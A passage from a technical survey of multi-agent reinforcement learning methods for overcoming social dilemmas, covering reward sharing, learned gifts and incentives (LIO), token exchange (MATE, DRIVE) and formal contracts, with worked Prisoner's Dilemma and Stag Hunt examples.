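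The numerator is the externality of agent $j$'s action on agent $i$, with agent $j$'s predicted behaviour as the baseline. As noted earlier, this baseline makes a habitual defector look harmless. It also makes a habitual helper look unhelpful. In Kong and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator −0.2. If agent $i$ correctly predicts that agent $j$ cooperates with probability $p$, it gives agent $j$ a proportion $1-p$ of its reward when agent $j$ cooperates, so the gift shrinks to zero as cooperation becomes certain. For agents that consider only the current round, cooperating earns more reward than defecting when $p$ is below 5/6, and less when it is above. Kong and colleagues' agents, which played 100 rounds, cooperated about 93 per cent of the time, whereas selfish learners ended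 up in mutual defection.

In Clean Up, three of four LASE agents picked apples and the fourth did all the cleaning. The cleaner earned nothing directly but received the most gifts. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, LASE scored about 0.80. Agents trained on the group's total reward collected more but scored about 0.50, because two of the four got nothing.

Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent among three players with fixed behaviour. The agent gave more reward to the player that always cleaned than to the one that always picked apples. Its predictions were evidently not accurate enough to eliminate its gifts to the cleaner.

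### Adjusting the weights between episodes

Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, return to the credo model of Radke and colleagues, in which an agent weights its own, its team's and the whole group's reward. Each agent now has a second learning policy that changes these weights every 96 episodes. It uses Q-learning to maximise the agent's own average reward after sharing. With a single pool for the whole group, agent $i$ would receive

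$$R'_i = (1-\omega_i)R_i + \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_j \omega_j}\sum_j \omega_j R_j$$

where $\omega_i$ is the proportion of its reward that it puts in. The full version adds a similar pool for each team.

An agent's share of the pool depends on the fraction of its reward that it contributes, not the amount. If a picker earning 10 and a cleaner earning 0 both contribute everything, each receives 5. If the picker contributes only half, it keeps 5 and receives a third of the 5 in the pool, for a total of about 6.7, while the cleaner gets about 3.3. The picker therefore gains by contributing less, as long as the cleaner keeps working.

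Six agents, in three teams of two, began Clean Up by sharing all their reward with the whole group. By adjusting their weights, they earned 34.2 per cent more than agents that kept sharing everything. Radke and colleagues had found about the same improvement by setting the weights by hand. Agents with fixed, team-focused weights earned slightly more than the adjusting agents but divided the reward less equally. When Tilbury and Radke trained new agents with the learned weights held fixed, the group earned slightly more than under any earlier setting and divided the reward much more equally than the team-focused group.

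All the agents started by sharing everything, so the experiment shows that they can correct too much sharing. Whether agents that start out selfish would learn to share is a harder question, because the first to share gives reward away before any other agent has changed its behaviour in return.

### What agents must know about each other's rewards

These methods need different information to set the weights, but all of them pass reward from one agent to another.

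| Method | What guides the weights | What agents or the system must observe |
|---|---|---|
| D3C | The agent's own return after sharing | Every agent's reward |
| Share trading | Trades or proposals that maximise the agent's own return | Rewards of every agent in which another holds a stake |
| Learning to Share | The group's total reward | Neighbours' rewards |
| LASE | The effect of others' actions on the agent's own return | Others' actions, and the giver's own reward |
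| Dynamic reward sharing | The agent's own return after sharing | All contributions to the pools |

The program that runs a simulated game calculates every reward, so it can easily share them between agents. Kong and colleagues point out that agents in realistic settings may not have access to one another's reward functions. LASE partly avoids this problem because an agent needs only its own expected return to decide how much to give.

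Rewards also have to be comparable. Willis and colleagues say reward transfer requires a common currency that all agents value equally. As in the earlier tax example, scaling up one agent's rewards can make its harmful actions appear worthwhile for the group. LASE's proportions don't depend on the scale of the giver's rewards, because the formula divides by their range. The size of the gift still depends on that scale, so the same proportion may be worth a lot to one recipient and very little to another.

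Finally, agents must report their rewards truthfully. Suppose two agents split everything equally, and one earns 10 but reports 6. It hands over 3 instead of 5 and keeps 7. D3C agents broadcast their own rewards, and the algorithm cannot check them. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but agents with separate owners would have an incentive to under-report. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges can remove that incentive under certain conditions, but none of these methods uses them.

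### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

An agent may be able to do without the others' reports. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a paper from October 2026, give each agent a model of its own reward, which it learns from its own experience. The agent then applies the model to what it sees the others do:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

Here $o_j$ and $o'_j$ are agent $j$'s observations before and after its action $a_j$, and $f_i$ is agent $i$'s reward model. The result estimates the reward agent $i$ would have received in agent $j$'s place. Agent $i$ substitutes this estimate for agent $j$'s true reward in a social preference, such as inequity aversion or a concern for the others' average reward.

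The method worked in three games, to varying degrees. In Escape Room with five agents, independent learners never pulled the lever, while the best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17. In Commons Harvest, the best self-referenced agents doubled the group's reward, but agents that saw the true rewards did even better. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to poor reward estimates, partly because the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned.

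In Clean Up, the most productive group consisted of agents that saw the true rewards and cared about the others' average reward. It collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. This comparison doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards, because the self-referenced agents also counted the reward they expected others to earn later. Without this correction, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it.

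Inequity aversion stopped producing cooperation when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, although the reward estimates were as accurate as before. Agents misjudged one another's prospects from views of unfamiliar places and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Another version, which applied the estimates to the policy update instead of the reward, still worked.

Mohamed and colleagues remove the need to observe or report rewards, but during training each agent still receives the others' observations and actions, which separate owners might also want to keep private. The agents transfer nothing to one another, so the method is a substitute for prosocial training rather than for reward exchange. An owner would still be tempted to switch off their agent's concern for others.

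It doesn't solve the problem of comparability either. The main experiments gave all agents the same reward function, so a model of one agent's reward could also predict another's. In a further test, two of five Clean Up agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced agents still divided returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards, with a similar total return. But the agents that valued apples most didn't get more of them in either group. They ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return.

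## Gifts and learned incentives

An agent that shares a fixed proportion of its reward gives to the others whether or not they help it. It could instead give reward at particular moments, for instance when another agent cleans the river. This kind of transfer is a gift, which the agent makes by its own action and without any binding condition. In the earlier example of a single encounter, B's unconditional gift of 6 did nothing to stop A. Gifts work as incentives only if recipients learn which behaviour earns them and givers have a reason to keep giving.

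### Giving as an action

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a gifting action to Harvest. Each of ten agents could fire a "gifting beam", which split a reward of 1 equally among the other agents in range, as well as the tagging beam from Perolat's experiments. The agents could not tell one another apart, and they learned with deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

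Lupu and Precup compared gifts that the giver pays for with gifts that create new reward.

| Kind of gift | Where the reward comes from | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No gifts | – | Harvest collapses between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovers |
| Zero-sum | The giver loses 1 | Small dip, then full recovery by about episode 2,500 |
| Fixed budget | Each agent can give away 40 per episode but can't keep any of it | Same collapse as without gifts |
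| Replenishable budget | An agent can give away 1 for every 2 apples it collects | Same collapse as without gifts |

Only the zero-sum gifts helped, and they seem to have done so mainly by accident. During training, the algorithm makes agents take some actions at random, so they fired the gifting beam whether or not it was useful. Under the zero-sum rule, each such gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. An agent could avoid this loss by tagging whoever stood in front of it, because the two beams had the same range. Lupu and Precup think this taught the agents early on to aim the tagging beam, so that when overharvesting began, they already had the skill that had eventually rescued Perolat's agents. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, but kept more of their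 competitors off the map.

Lupu and Precup also suggest that the gifts encouraged restraint. When they disabled both beams in trained agents, the zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, although they too eventually became greedy. This evidence is weaker because the gifting beam gave every agent in range the same amount, and Lupu and Precup did not check whether restrained agents received more.

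All the agents eventually stopped giving. Those with budgets still chose the gift action occasionally, but only to wait once their budget was empty. Lupu and Precup point to research on animals, in which reciprocal altruism requires many chances to help and a way to identify cheaters. Their agents had many chances to help but could not tell who had given them what.

### Why selfish agents stop giving

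Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum gifts leave the Nash equilibria of a one-shot game unchanged. Every agent chooses an ordinary action $s_i$ and a gift $g_i \ge 0$ at the same time, and the others divide the gift equally. If $\mu_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s payoff in the original game, its payoff with gifts is

$$\mu_i(s) - g_i + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j$$

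If the other agents' choices are fixed, so is the last term, and agent $i$ would gain exactly $g_i$ by taking the same action and giving nothing. Every action with a gift is therefore worse for agent $i$ than the same action without one, whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can include a gift. When all gifts are zero, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the equilibria are also the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

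The proof relies on a gift lowering the giver's reward without committing the recipient to anything. It also assumes that agents choose their gifts before they see what the others do and that the game then ends, so no agent can reward cooperation or punish a defector by withholding the next gift. In a repeated game, an agent can make its cooperation conditional on continued gifts, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may create new equilibria. The proof doesn't cover binding promises to transfer reward in return for cooperation, because the transfer would depend on the recipient's action. It also doesn't cover gifts from a budget that the agent can't keep, because the agent is then indifferent to giving the budget away.

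### How gifts can still steer learning

Gifts can affect which equilibrium agents reach when a game has more than one. Wang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt, with a variable payoff $r$ for hunting alone.

| | B hunts | B forages |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts** | 2, 2 | $r$, 1 |
| **A forages** | 1, $r$ | 1, 1 |

Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. With $r=-2$, as in the earlier example, hunting is worthwhile if the partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. The threshold rises to 87.5 per cent at $r=-6$ and to about 92 per cent at $r=-10$. Two untrained agents rarely hunt that reliably, so selfish learners tend to end up foraging.

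Wang and colleagues let each agent add a gift of 10 to its action and trained deep Q-networks 1,024 times from random starting points. The table gives the percentage of runs in which all agents learned to hunt.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, $r=-2$ | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Two players, $r=-6$ | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Two players, $r=-10$ | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Three players, $r=-6$ | 7.8 | 12.1 |
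| Four players, $r=-6$ | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Two players, $r=-6$, ten rounds | 0.0 | 19.7 |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest. They made results slightly worse in the safest version, perhaps because agents learn more slowly with four actions to explore than with two. Even with gifts, about four-fifths of the two-player runs ended in foraging.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting alone. At $r=-6$, a gift of 10 raises a lone hunter's payoff from −6 to 4, but the same gift raises a forager's payoff from 1 to 11. In a one-shot game, the partner chooses its gift without seeing the recipient's action, so the expected gift is the same whether the recipient hunts or forages. On average, then, receiving gifts can't make hunting more attractive than foraging.

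Their equations suggest that the reward an agent loses by giving matters more. In a simplified model, agents follow the exact gradient of their expected reward instead of estimating it. Because this loss is large, agents learn to choose the two actions that include a gift less often. Most of that probability moves to whichever of the other two actions the agent already chooses more often. An agent that leans towards hunting, but too weakly to learn it without gifts, may therefore learn to hunt. An agent that leans towards foraging would usually have learned to forage anyway. In this model, gifts increased the share of starting points from which both agents learned to hunt, and larger gifts increased it further.

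None of this helps in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no good equilibrium to steer towards. Even when agents can reward or punish each other's behaviour, each would rather leave the expense to the others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, a 2021 paper with that title, demonstrates this for punishment. Its agents can defect, cooperate, or cooperate and also pay a cost $k$ to punish defectors. If agent $j$ defects with probability $\theta_j^D$, the learning signal for punishing, compared with simply cooperating, is

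$$-k\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j^{D}$$

This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so agents learn to stop punishing. The paper calls the problem a second-order social dilemma. It proposes training agents so that those that behave alike also give similar incentives. That works if one designer trains all the agents, but a self-interested owner would prefer an agent that lets others do the punishing.

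### Learning what to reward

Agents also find it hard to learn that giving benefits the giver. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it in the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which decides how much reward to give each of the others. Training repeats four steps:

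1. The agents play an episode. Agent $i$'s incentive function, which has adjustable parameters $\eta_i$, takes in agent $i$'s observation and the others' actions. It then gives each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each recipient $j$ adds these gifts to its own reward and updates its policy $\pi_j$, whose parameters are $\theta_j$:

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j}\log \pi_j(a_j^t \mid o_j^t)\,G_j^t$$

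Here $\beta$ is the step size, $o_j^t$ and $a_j^t$ are the recipient's observation and action at time $t$, and $G_j^t$ is its return from then on, including gifts. The update makes an action more likely if a high return followed it.

3. The agents play another episode with their new policies, and agent $i$ records the reward $J_i$ that it gets from the environment.
4. Agent $i$ calculates how different incentives would have changed that reward:

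$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i$$

The first factor is the effect of agent $i$'s incentives on the recipient's new policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on agent $i$'s own reward. Agent $i$ adjusts its incentives in the direction of their product, so it learns to reward behaviour that benefits itself.

LIO discourages unnecessary gifts with a penalty that only affects the training of the incentive function, and it doesn't subtract gifts from the giver's reward. In Clean Up the penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so a gift of 1 counted as 0.0001 against the giver and as a full 1 for the recipient. In Lupu and Precup's terms, these gifts are much closer to gifts from a budget than to zero-sum transfers.

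### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma from the share-trading experiments. Each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3.

Suppose player 1 gives player 2 a reward of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, and player 2 cooperates with probability $p$. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounted future, player 2's update is

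$$\hat p = p + 0.1\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

The −1 is the reward player 2 loses by cooperating. If $p = 0.5$, $\eta_C = 0.8$ and $\eta_D = 0.2$, the incentive for cooperating exceeds the incentive for defecting by only 0.6. This is less than the loss of 1, so $p$ falls to 0.46.

Player 1 now calculates that raising the reward $\eta_C$ by one unit would have raised player 2's probability of cooperating by 0.1. Player 2's cooperation is worth 2 to player 1, so the gradient is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. With its own step size of 0.1, player 1 raises $\eta_C$ by 0.02, to 0.82. The same calculation with the opposite sign lowers $\eta_D$ to 0.18.

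Each further update widens the gap between the two incentives by 0.04. After ten updates, $\eta_C$ is 1 and $\eta_D$ is 0, so player 2 gains as much from cooperating as from defecting. By then its probability of cooperating has fallen to 0.28, but it starts to rise as the gap keeps widening. Since player 2 is adjusting its incentives for player 1 in the same way, both end up cooperating.

Yang and colleagues prove this result with the penalty set to zero, so giving does not reduce the giver's reward. If gifts in the example were deducted from player 1's reward, raising $\eta_C$ by one unit would immediately reduce that reward by 0.5, because player 2 cooperates half the time at the start. The resulting change in player 2's policy would add only 0.2 after one update. Player 1 would therefore reduce the incentive, although in the long run it would gain by giving slightly more than 1 for cooperation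 worth 2. Yang and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments. When the penalty was too large, agents stopped giving before they could learn what effect their gifts had.

### LIO in Escape Room and Clean Up

With learned policies instead of exact formulas, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma over 20 runs. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. The LIO agent was pursuing its own reward, which its gifts did not reduce. The ordinary learner therefore received −3 from the game, compared with −2 under mutual defection, and only the gifts made up the difference. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

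In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward with both two and three agents. Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary learners an action for sending reward. These learners solved the game in some runs and failed in others, which supports the argument that agents need to take the recipient's learning into account.

In Clean Up, Yang and colleagues trained two agents on a 7-by-7 and a 10-by-10 map, with five runs of each method. The LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and nearly as many as a central program that controlled both agents. One LIO agent cleaned, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also discovered that cleaning makes apples grow, but then they competed for them.

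Yang and colleagues paired the apple picker with scripted agents to see which behavior it had learned to reward. In several tests during the first 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to an agent that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner almost always cleaned successfully, so the picker had probably forgotten how to tell the two apart for lack of practice. An agent that could fake cleaning might still have received rewards.

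These results show that selfish learners can find a good division of labour without a central planner, at least in pairs. With three agents, Schmid and colleagues found no clear roles under LIO. The cleaner also works in return for gifts that take almost nothing from the picker. This is possible in a simulator because the program can create reward at will. If the two agents had separate owners, the picker's owner would have to provide something the cleaner's owner valued.

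### What the giver must know

To calculate the gradient, a LIO agent must predict how each recipient will learn. In the basic method, it has direct access to the others' policy parameters and learning updates. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised method, in which each agent watches the others' actions, fits a model of their policies after every episode and simulates their updates. The decentralised agents solved both versions of Escape Room, though more slowly.

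The simulation still requires each recipient's observations and rewards, and the knowledge that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to give sensible incentives needs this information anyway, but an employer can pay for finished work without knowing how the worker learns. LIO needs more information than the employer because its agents can't announce what they will reward, so recipients have to discover it by trial and error.

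Recipients can't refuse gifts and treat every gift as equal to reward from the environment, but they otherwise need no special program. LIO can therefore influence ordinary self-interested learners if the giver has enough information about them and can give reward without losing much of its own.

### Exchanging tokens

MATE, short for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, replaces learned incentives with a fixed procedure. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that it produced significantly more cooperation than earlier methods in three social dilemmas. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes the two phases of each step:

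1. An agent compares its reward with its average reward in the current episode. If it is doing at least as well as the average, it sends a token worth $x$ to each of its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same comparison. If the result is at least as good as its average, it answers with $+x$, and otherwise with $-x$.

Both the tokens and the answers count as reward. When two agents cooperate, each receives a token and a positive answer, so each gains $2x$. A defector is doing well, so it also sends a token. Its victim is still doing badly even with the token, so it answers with $-x$. The defector therefore loses $x$, and the victim gains $x$ from the token.

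Unlike zero-sum gifts, these tokens create new reward when agents cooperate. Their value must also suit the game. With a token worth 1, the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma above becomes a game in which cooperating is never worse than defecting. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the general condition. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting alone and $S$ for cooperating alone. The token must satisfy

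$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

Here $P-S = 1$ and $(T-R)/3 = 1/3$, so $x$ must be at least 1. Multiplying every payoff by 10 would leave the dilemma the same, but the token would have to be worth at least 10.

MATE also relies on an exploited agent's reward being below its average. If a defector exploits the same partner in every round, the partner's average reward also falls to −3. The partner's current reward is then no worse than its average, so by the rules above it would start to respond with $+x$. Such steady exploitation is probably rare early in training, because learning agents keep varying their behaviour.

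Several later methods aim to avoid choosing $x$ by hand. *MEDIATE* (2024) is meant to work without setting the token's value in advance. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share signals about whether they are improving and penalise themselves for inequality. Four agents learned faster with this method than with MATE.

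### Incentives that follow the scale of rewards

Altmann and colleagues dispense with tokens altogether. In their method, called DRIVE, agents exchange differences between their rewards. An agent $i$ that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward $u_i$ to its neighbour $j$. The neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward $\bar u_j$ and sends back the difference:

$$\Delta = \bar u_j - u_i$$

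Agent $i$ adds $\Delta$ to its reward, and agent $j$ subtracts the same amount from its own. If only agent $i$ sends its reward, it ends up with $u_i + \bar u_j - u_i = \bar u_j$, its neighbour's average reward. With two agents, DRIVE only moves reward from one to the other.

Suppose a defector gets 0 and has exploited its neighbour long enough to bring the neighbour's average down to −3. DRIVE swaps their payoffs, so the defector ends up with −3 and the neighbour with 0. This makes cooperation the dominant action. The table compares player A's rewards under MATE and DRIVE, before and after multiplying the game's payoffs by 10. The MATE token stays at 1, and the DRIVE figures assume that each agent's average has settled at its current payoff.

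| A's action, B's action | Original game | MATE | DRIVE | Game × 10 | MATE | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −30 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3 | −2 | 0 | −30 | −29 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2 | −2 | −2 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

In the larger game, a token of 1 is too small to offset the gain from defecting, so defection is dominant again under MATE. DRIVE's reward differences grow with the payoffs, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them because the constant cancels. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE keeps cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma under any such change, as long as it affects all agents equally.

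The first defection after a long period of cooperation brings almost no penalty. The neighbour's average is still close to −1, so the defector ends up with about −1, almost the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows only as the neighbour's average falls. Altmann and colleagues accept this delay because using current rewards on both sides would let a single unlucky round trigger a large transfer.

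They tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, running each experiment 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in both larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The team then tested four ways of changing the rewards during training: raising them steadily to five times their original size, letting them decay to about 2 per cent, raising them in steps starting at ten times the original, and making them rise and fall in waves that repeatedly came close to zero.

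DRIVE remained cooperative throughout, apart from brief dips when the waves neared zero and left almost no reward to distinguish cooperation from defection. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO maintained its performance in Coins with four agents but deteriorated in the other games.

Smaller payoffs make the condition on $x$ easier to meet, so tokens that are too small can't explain why MATE fails when rewards shrink. Altmann and colleagues point out that fixed incentives can also become too strong. A token of 1 is 50 times a reward that has shrunk to 0.02, so agents may learn to collect tokens and largely ignore the game.

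### Agents that don't follow the procedure

Both MATE and DRIVE depend on agents reporting their own success. In DRIVE, a defector ends up with −3 if it sends its reward but keeps its 0 if it stays silent. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, a cooperating agent gains nothing from the exchange, because mutual cooperation still gives each agent −1. A self-interested agent would therefore do best to defect and stay silent, which restores the original dilemma. Staying silent also works against MATE, because a defector that sends no token gets no negative response.

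An agent can also gain reward by replying falsely. In DRIVE, the replying agent subtracts $\Delta$ from its own reward, so the more it exaggerates its losses, the more reward it takes from the sender. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties.

Larger groups are less fragile in one respect, because a defector that reports its reward to several neighbours adds only the most negative reply to that reward. One honest victim is therefore enough to penalise it, even if the others don't answer. But the penalty still depends on the defector sending a report. As Altmann and colleagues concede, no scheme based on such reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends one.

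DRIVE and MATE are therefore ways for a designer to train a whole group without a central controller. Each agent learns selfishly from the reward it receives, but the procedure determines that reward, and an agent's selfish owner would want to change the procedure. LIO requires less of recipients because an agent that runs it can influence one that doesn't, whereas in DRIVE and MATE an agent can escape the penalty by not taking part.

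### Paying for help with separate money

*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, August 2026) separates payments from reward altogether. Two Q-learning agents take turns for 20 steps. On its turn, an agent can either do nothing or help the other, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 100. After 5,000 training episodes, neither agent ever helped, and both earned nothing.

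Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of money. Money added nothing to an agent's reward, and an agent couldn't spend more than it had. Before each turn, the agent that would benefit could pay one unit to the other, and a contract then required the other to help. With this rule, the agents learned to pay every time. Each helped on all ten of its turns and earned $10 \times 100 - 10 \times 1 = 990$.

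Besides money, the two versions differ in what the agents observe. In the first, an agent saw only whose turn it was and how many steps had passed. Reciprocity was impossible because an agent could not base its help on whether the other had helped before. In the second, the agents also saw both money balances, which partly record who has helped whom. Lu and colleagues regard this record as the main purpose of money, since it is much simpler to learn from than a full history.

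The contract probably explains more of the result than the record does. Once an agent has paid, the recipient automatically helps, so the payer receives 100 in the same step. The payer doesn't have to wait for the other agent to learn anything, which is the difficulty LIO was built to overcome.

If that agent could take the money and still refuse to help, cooperation would be much harder to sustain. Money is worthless after step 20, so a selfish agent would refuse on the last turn. By the same backward reasoning as in other games of known length, it would also refuse on every earlier turn. Agents that learn by trial and error might not reason that far, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether such agents would help without being obliged to.

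## Contracts that make payments conditional

The recipient of a gift can keep the reward without changing its behaviour, but in the trading experiment of Lu and colleagues, a payment obliged the recipient to help. A contract creates this kind of obligation for a whole game. It is a binding rule, fixed before play, that transfers reward between agents according to states and actions. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let the agents choose the rule and proved that, under certain conditions, selfish agents will choose one that maximises welfare.

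### Propose, vote, play

One agent, the proposer, picks a contract $\theta$ from a set of permitted contracts. Every other agent then accepts or refuses it. If all of them accept, agent $i$'s reward for the joint action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the amount agent $i$ receives, or pays if negative. The transfers sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. If any agent refuses the contract, all agents play the original game.

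A signed contract changes rewards but forbids nothing. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 1.5, while defecting brings 1. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, so both players cooperate and neither pays. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect, because a player gains only 1 by defecting without the contract.

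The advantage of contracts over reward exchange grows with the size of the group. In the 100-player dilemma described earlier, where a cooperator's benefit of 3 is divided among the others, agents had to give away about 97 per cent of their reward. A contract could make each defector pay a fine of 1.5, divided among the other 99. An agent that defected would gain 1 but pay 1.5, and it would receive its share of any other agents' fines whether or not it defected. All 100 agents would therefore cooperate and keep their whole reward. But someone must be able to recognise a defection, which reward exchange never requires.

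### Why a selfish proposer maximises welfare

The theorem applies to Markov games in which every agent observes everything. If the set of permitted contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare. Requiring subgame perfection rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse an offer that the agent would gain by accepting.

The proof begins with a limit on what the proposer can get. Let agent 1 be the proposer, let $V_i$ be the return that agent $i$ expects if there is no contract, and let $W^*$ be the highest possible welfare. Agent $i$ won't sign for less than $V_i$, and the agents together can't receive more than $W^*$. The proposer's return $U_1$ therefore satisfies

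$$U_1 \le W^* - \sum_{i \ge 2} V_i$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a two-part contract. The first part specifies a welfare-maximising joint action for every state and makes any agent that departs from it pay the others a penalty. If the penalty exceeds any gain from departing, every agent complies. The second part adjusts the payments between complying agents so that each agent $i$ other than the proposer ends up with exactly $V_i$ and the proposer keeps the rest.

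Suppose an equilibrium had lower welfare. The other agents would still receive at least $V_i$ each, so the proposer would bear the whole shortfall. The proposer could then gain by switching to the contract just described and offering each of the others slightly more than $V_i$, which they would accept. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so no equilibrium can have lower welfare.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $V_i$ is 1 for each player and $W^*$ is 6, so a proposer A can get up to 5. A contract with the following payoffs would achieve this:

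| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 1 | 3.5, 0.5 |
| **A defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is dominant for both players, and each cell has the same total as in the original game. B ends up with 1, the same as without a contract. The theorem guarantees the largest total, but the proposer gets the entire gain, as Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge. Under the simpler contract with a payment of 1.5, both players get 3, but a proposer free to write any contract would not offer it.

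This extends Coase's bargain to many agents and steps. In larger groups, the temptation to let others pay undermines such bargains, but the unanimity rule removes it. In the earlier example, ten agents each lose 1 from an act that earns A a reward of 4. Suppose a contract has each of the ten pay 0.5 to A for abstaining. An agent that refuses to sign cancels the deal for everyone and loses 1 instead of 0.5, so it does better to sign.

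### Where the proof can fail

The penalties depend on the state and on everyone's actions, so whoever applies the contract has to observe both. The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even under partial observation. This is easiest to see when a contract can include a fixed payment for signing. The proposer can then collect whatever the others gain, so it prefers the contract with the highest total welfare, and adding contracts to the set can't lower that total. The result doesn't guarantee the highest possible welfare, and a larger set is harder for learning agents to search.

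A contract can fail to prevent harm if its payments depend on whether harm occurred but not on which agent caused it. Suppose two agents can each clean part of a river. Cleaning lowers an agent's own reward by 3, and each clean part raises a third agent's reward by 5. Payments can depend only on whether both parts are clean. If one cleaner stays idle, the other's work doesn't change any payment and still lowers its own reward, so it is better off staying idle too. The contract can make cleaning worthwhile for an agent that expects the other to clean, but no payment can remove the equilibrium in which neither cleans.

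Transfers may also have to be very large. In Harvest, with apples worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent's return from any point lies between 0 and 100. Ignoring the contract's other payments, a penalty of just over 100 apples would therefore deter every deviation. A much smaller penalty might be enough, but the proposer would have to know how small it could be. Agents that learn by trying actions at random would also incur the large penalty constantly before they learned to comply.

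Enforcement has to be reliable, or the payment has to rise to make up for it. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to pay the 1.5 only with probability $q$, cooperation remains dominant only while

$$1.5\,q > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac23$$

Doubling the payment to 3 lowers the threshold to 1/3. In a simulator, $q$ is 1 because the program adds the transfers to the rewards automatically.

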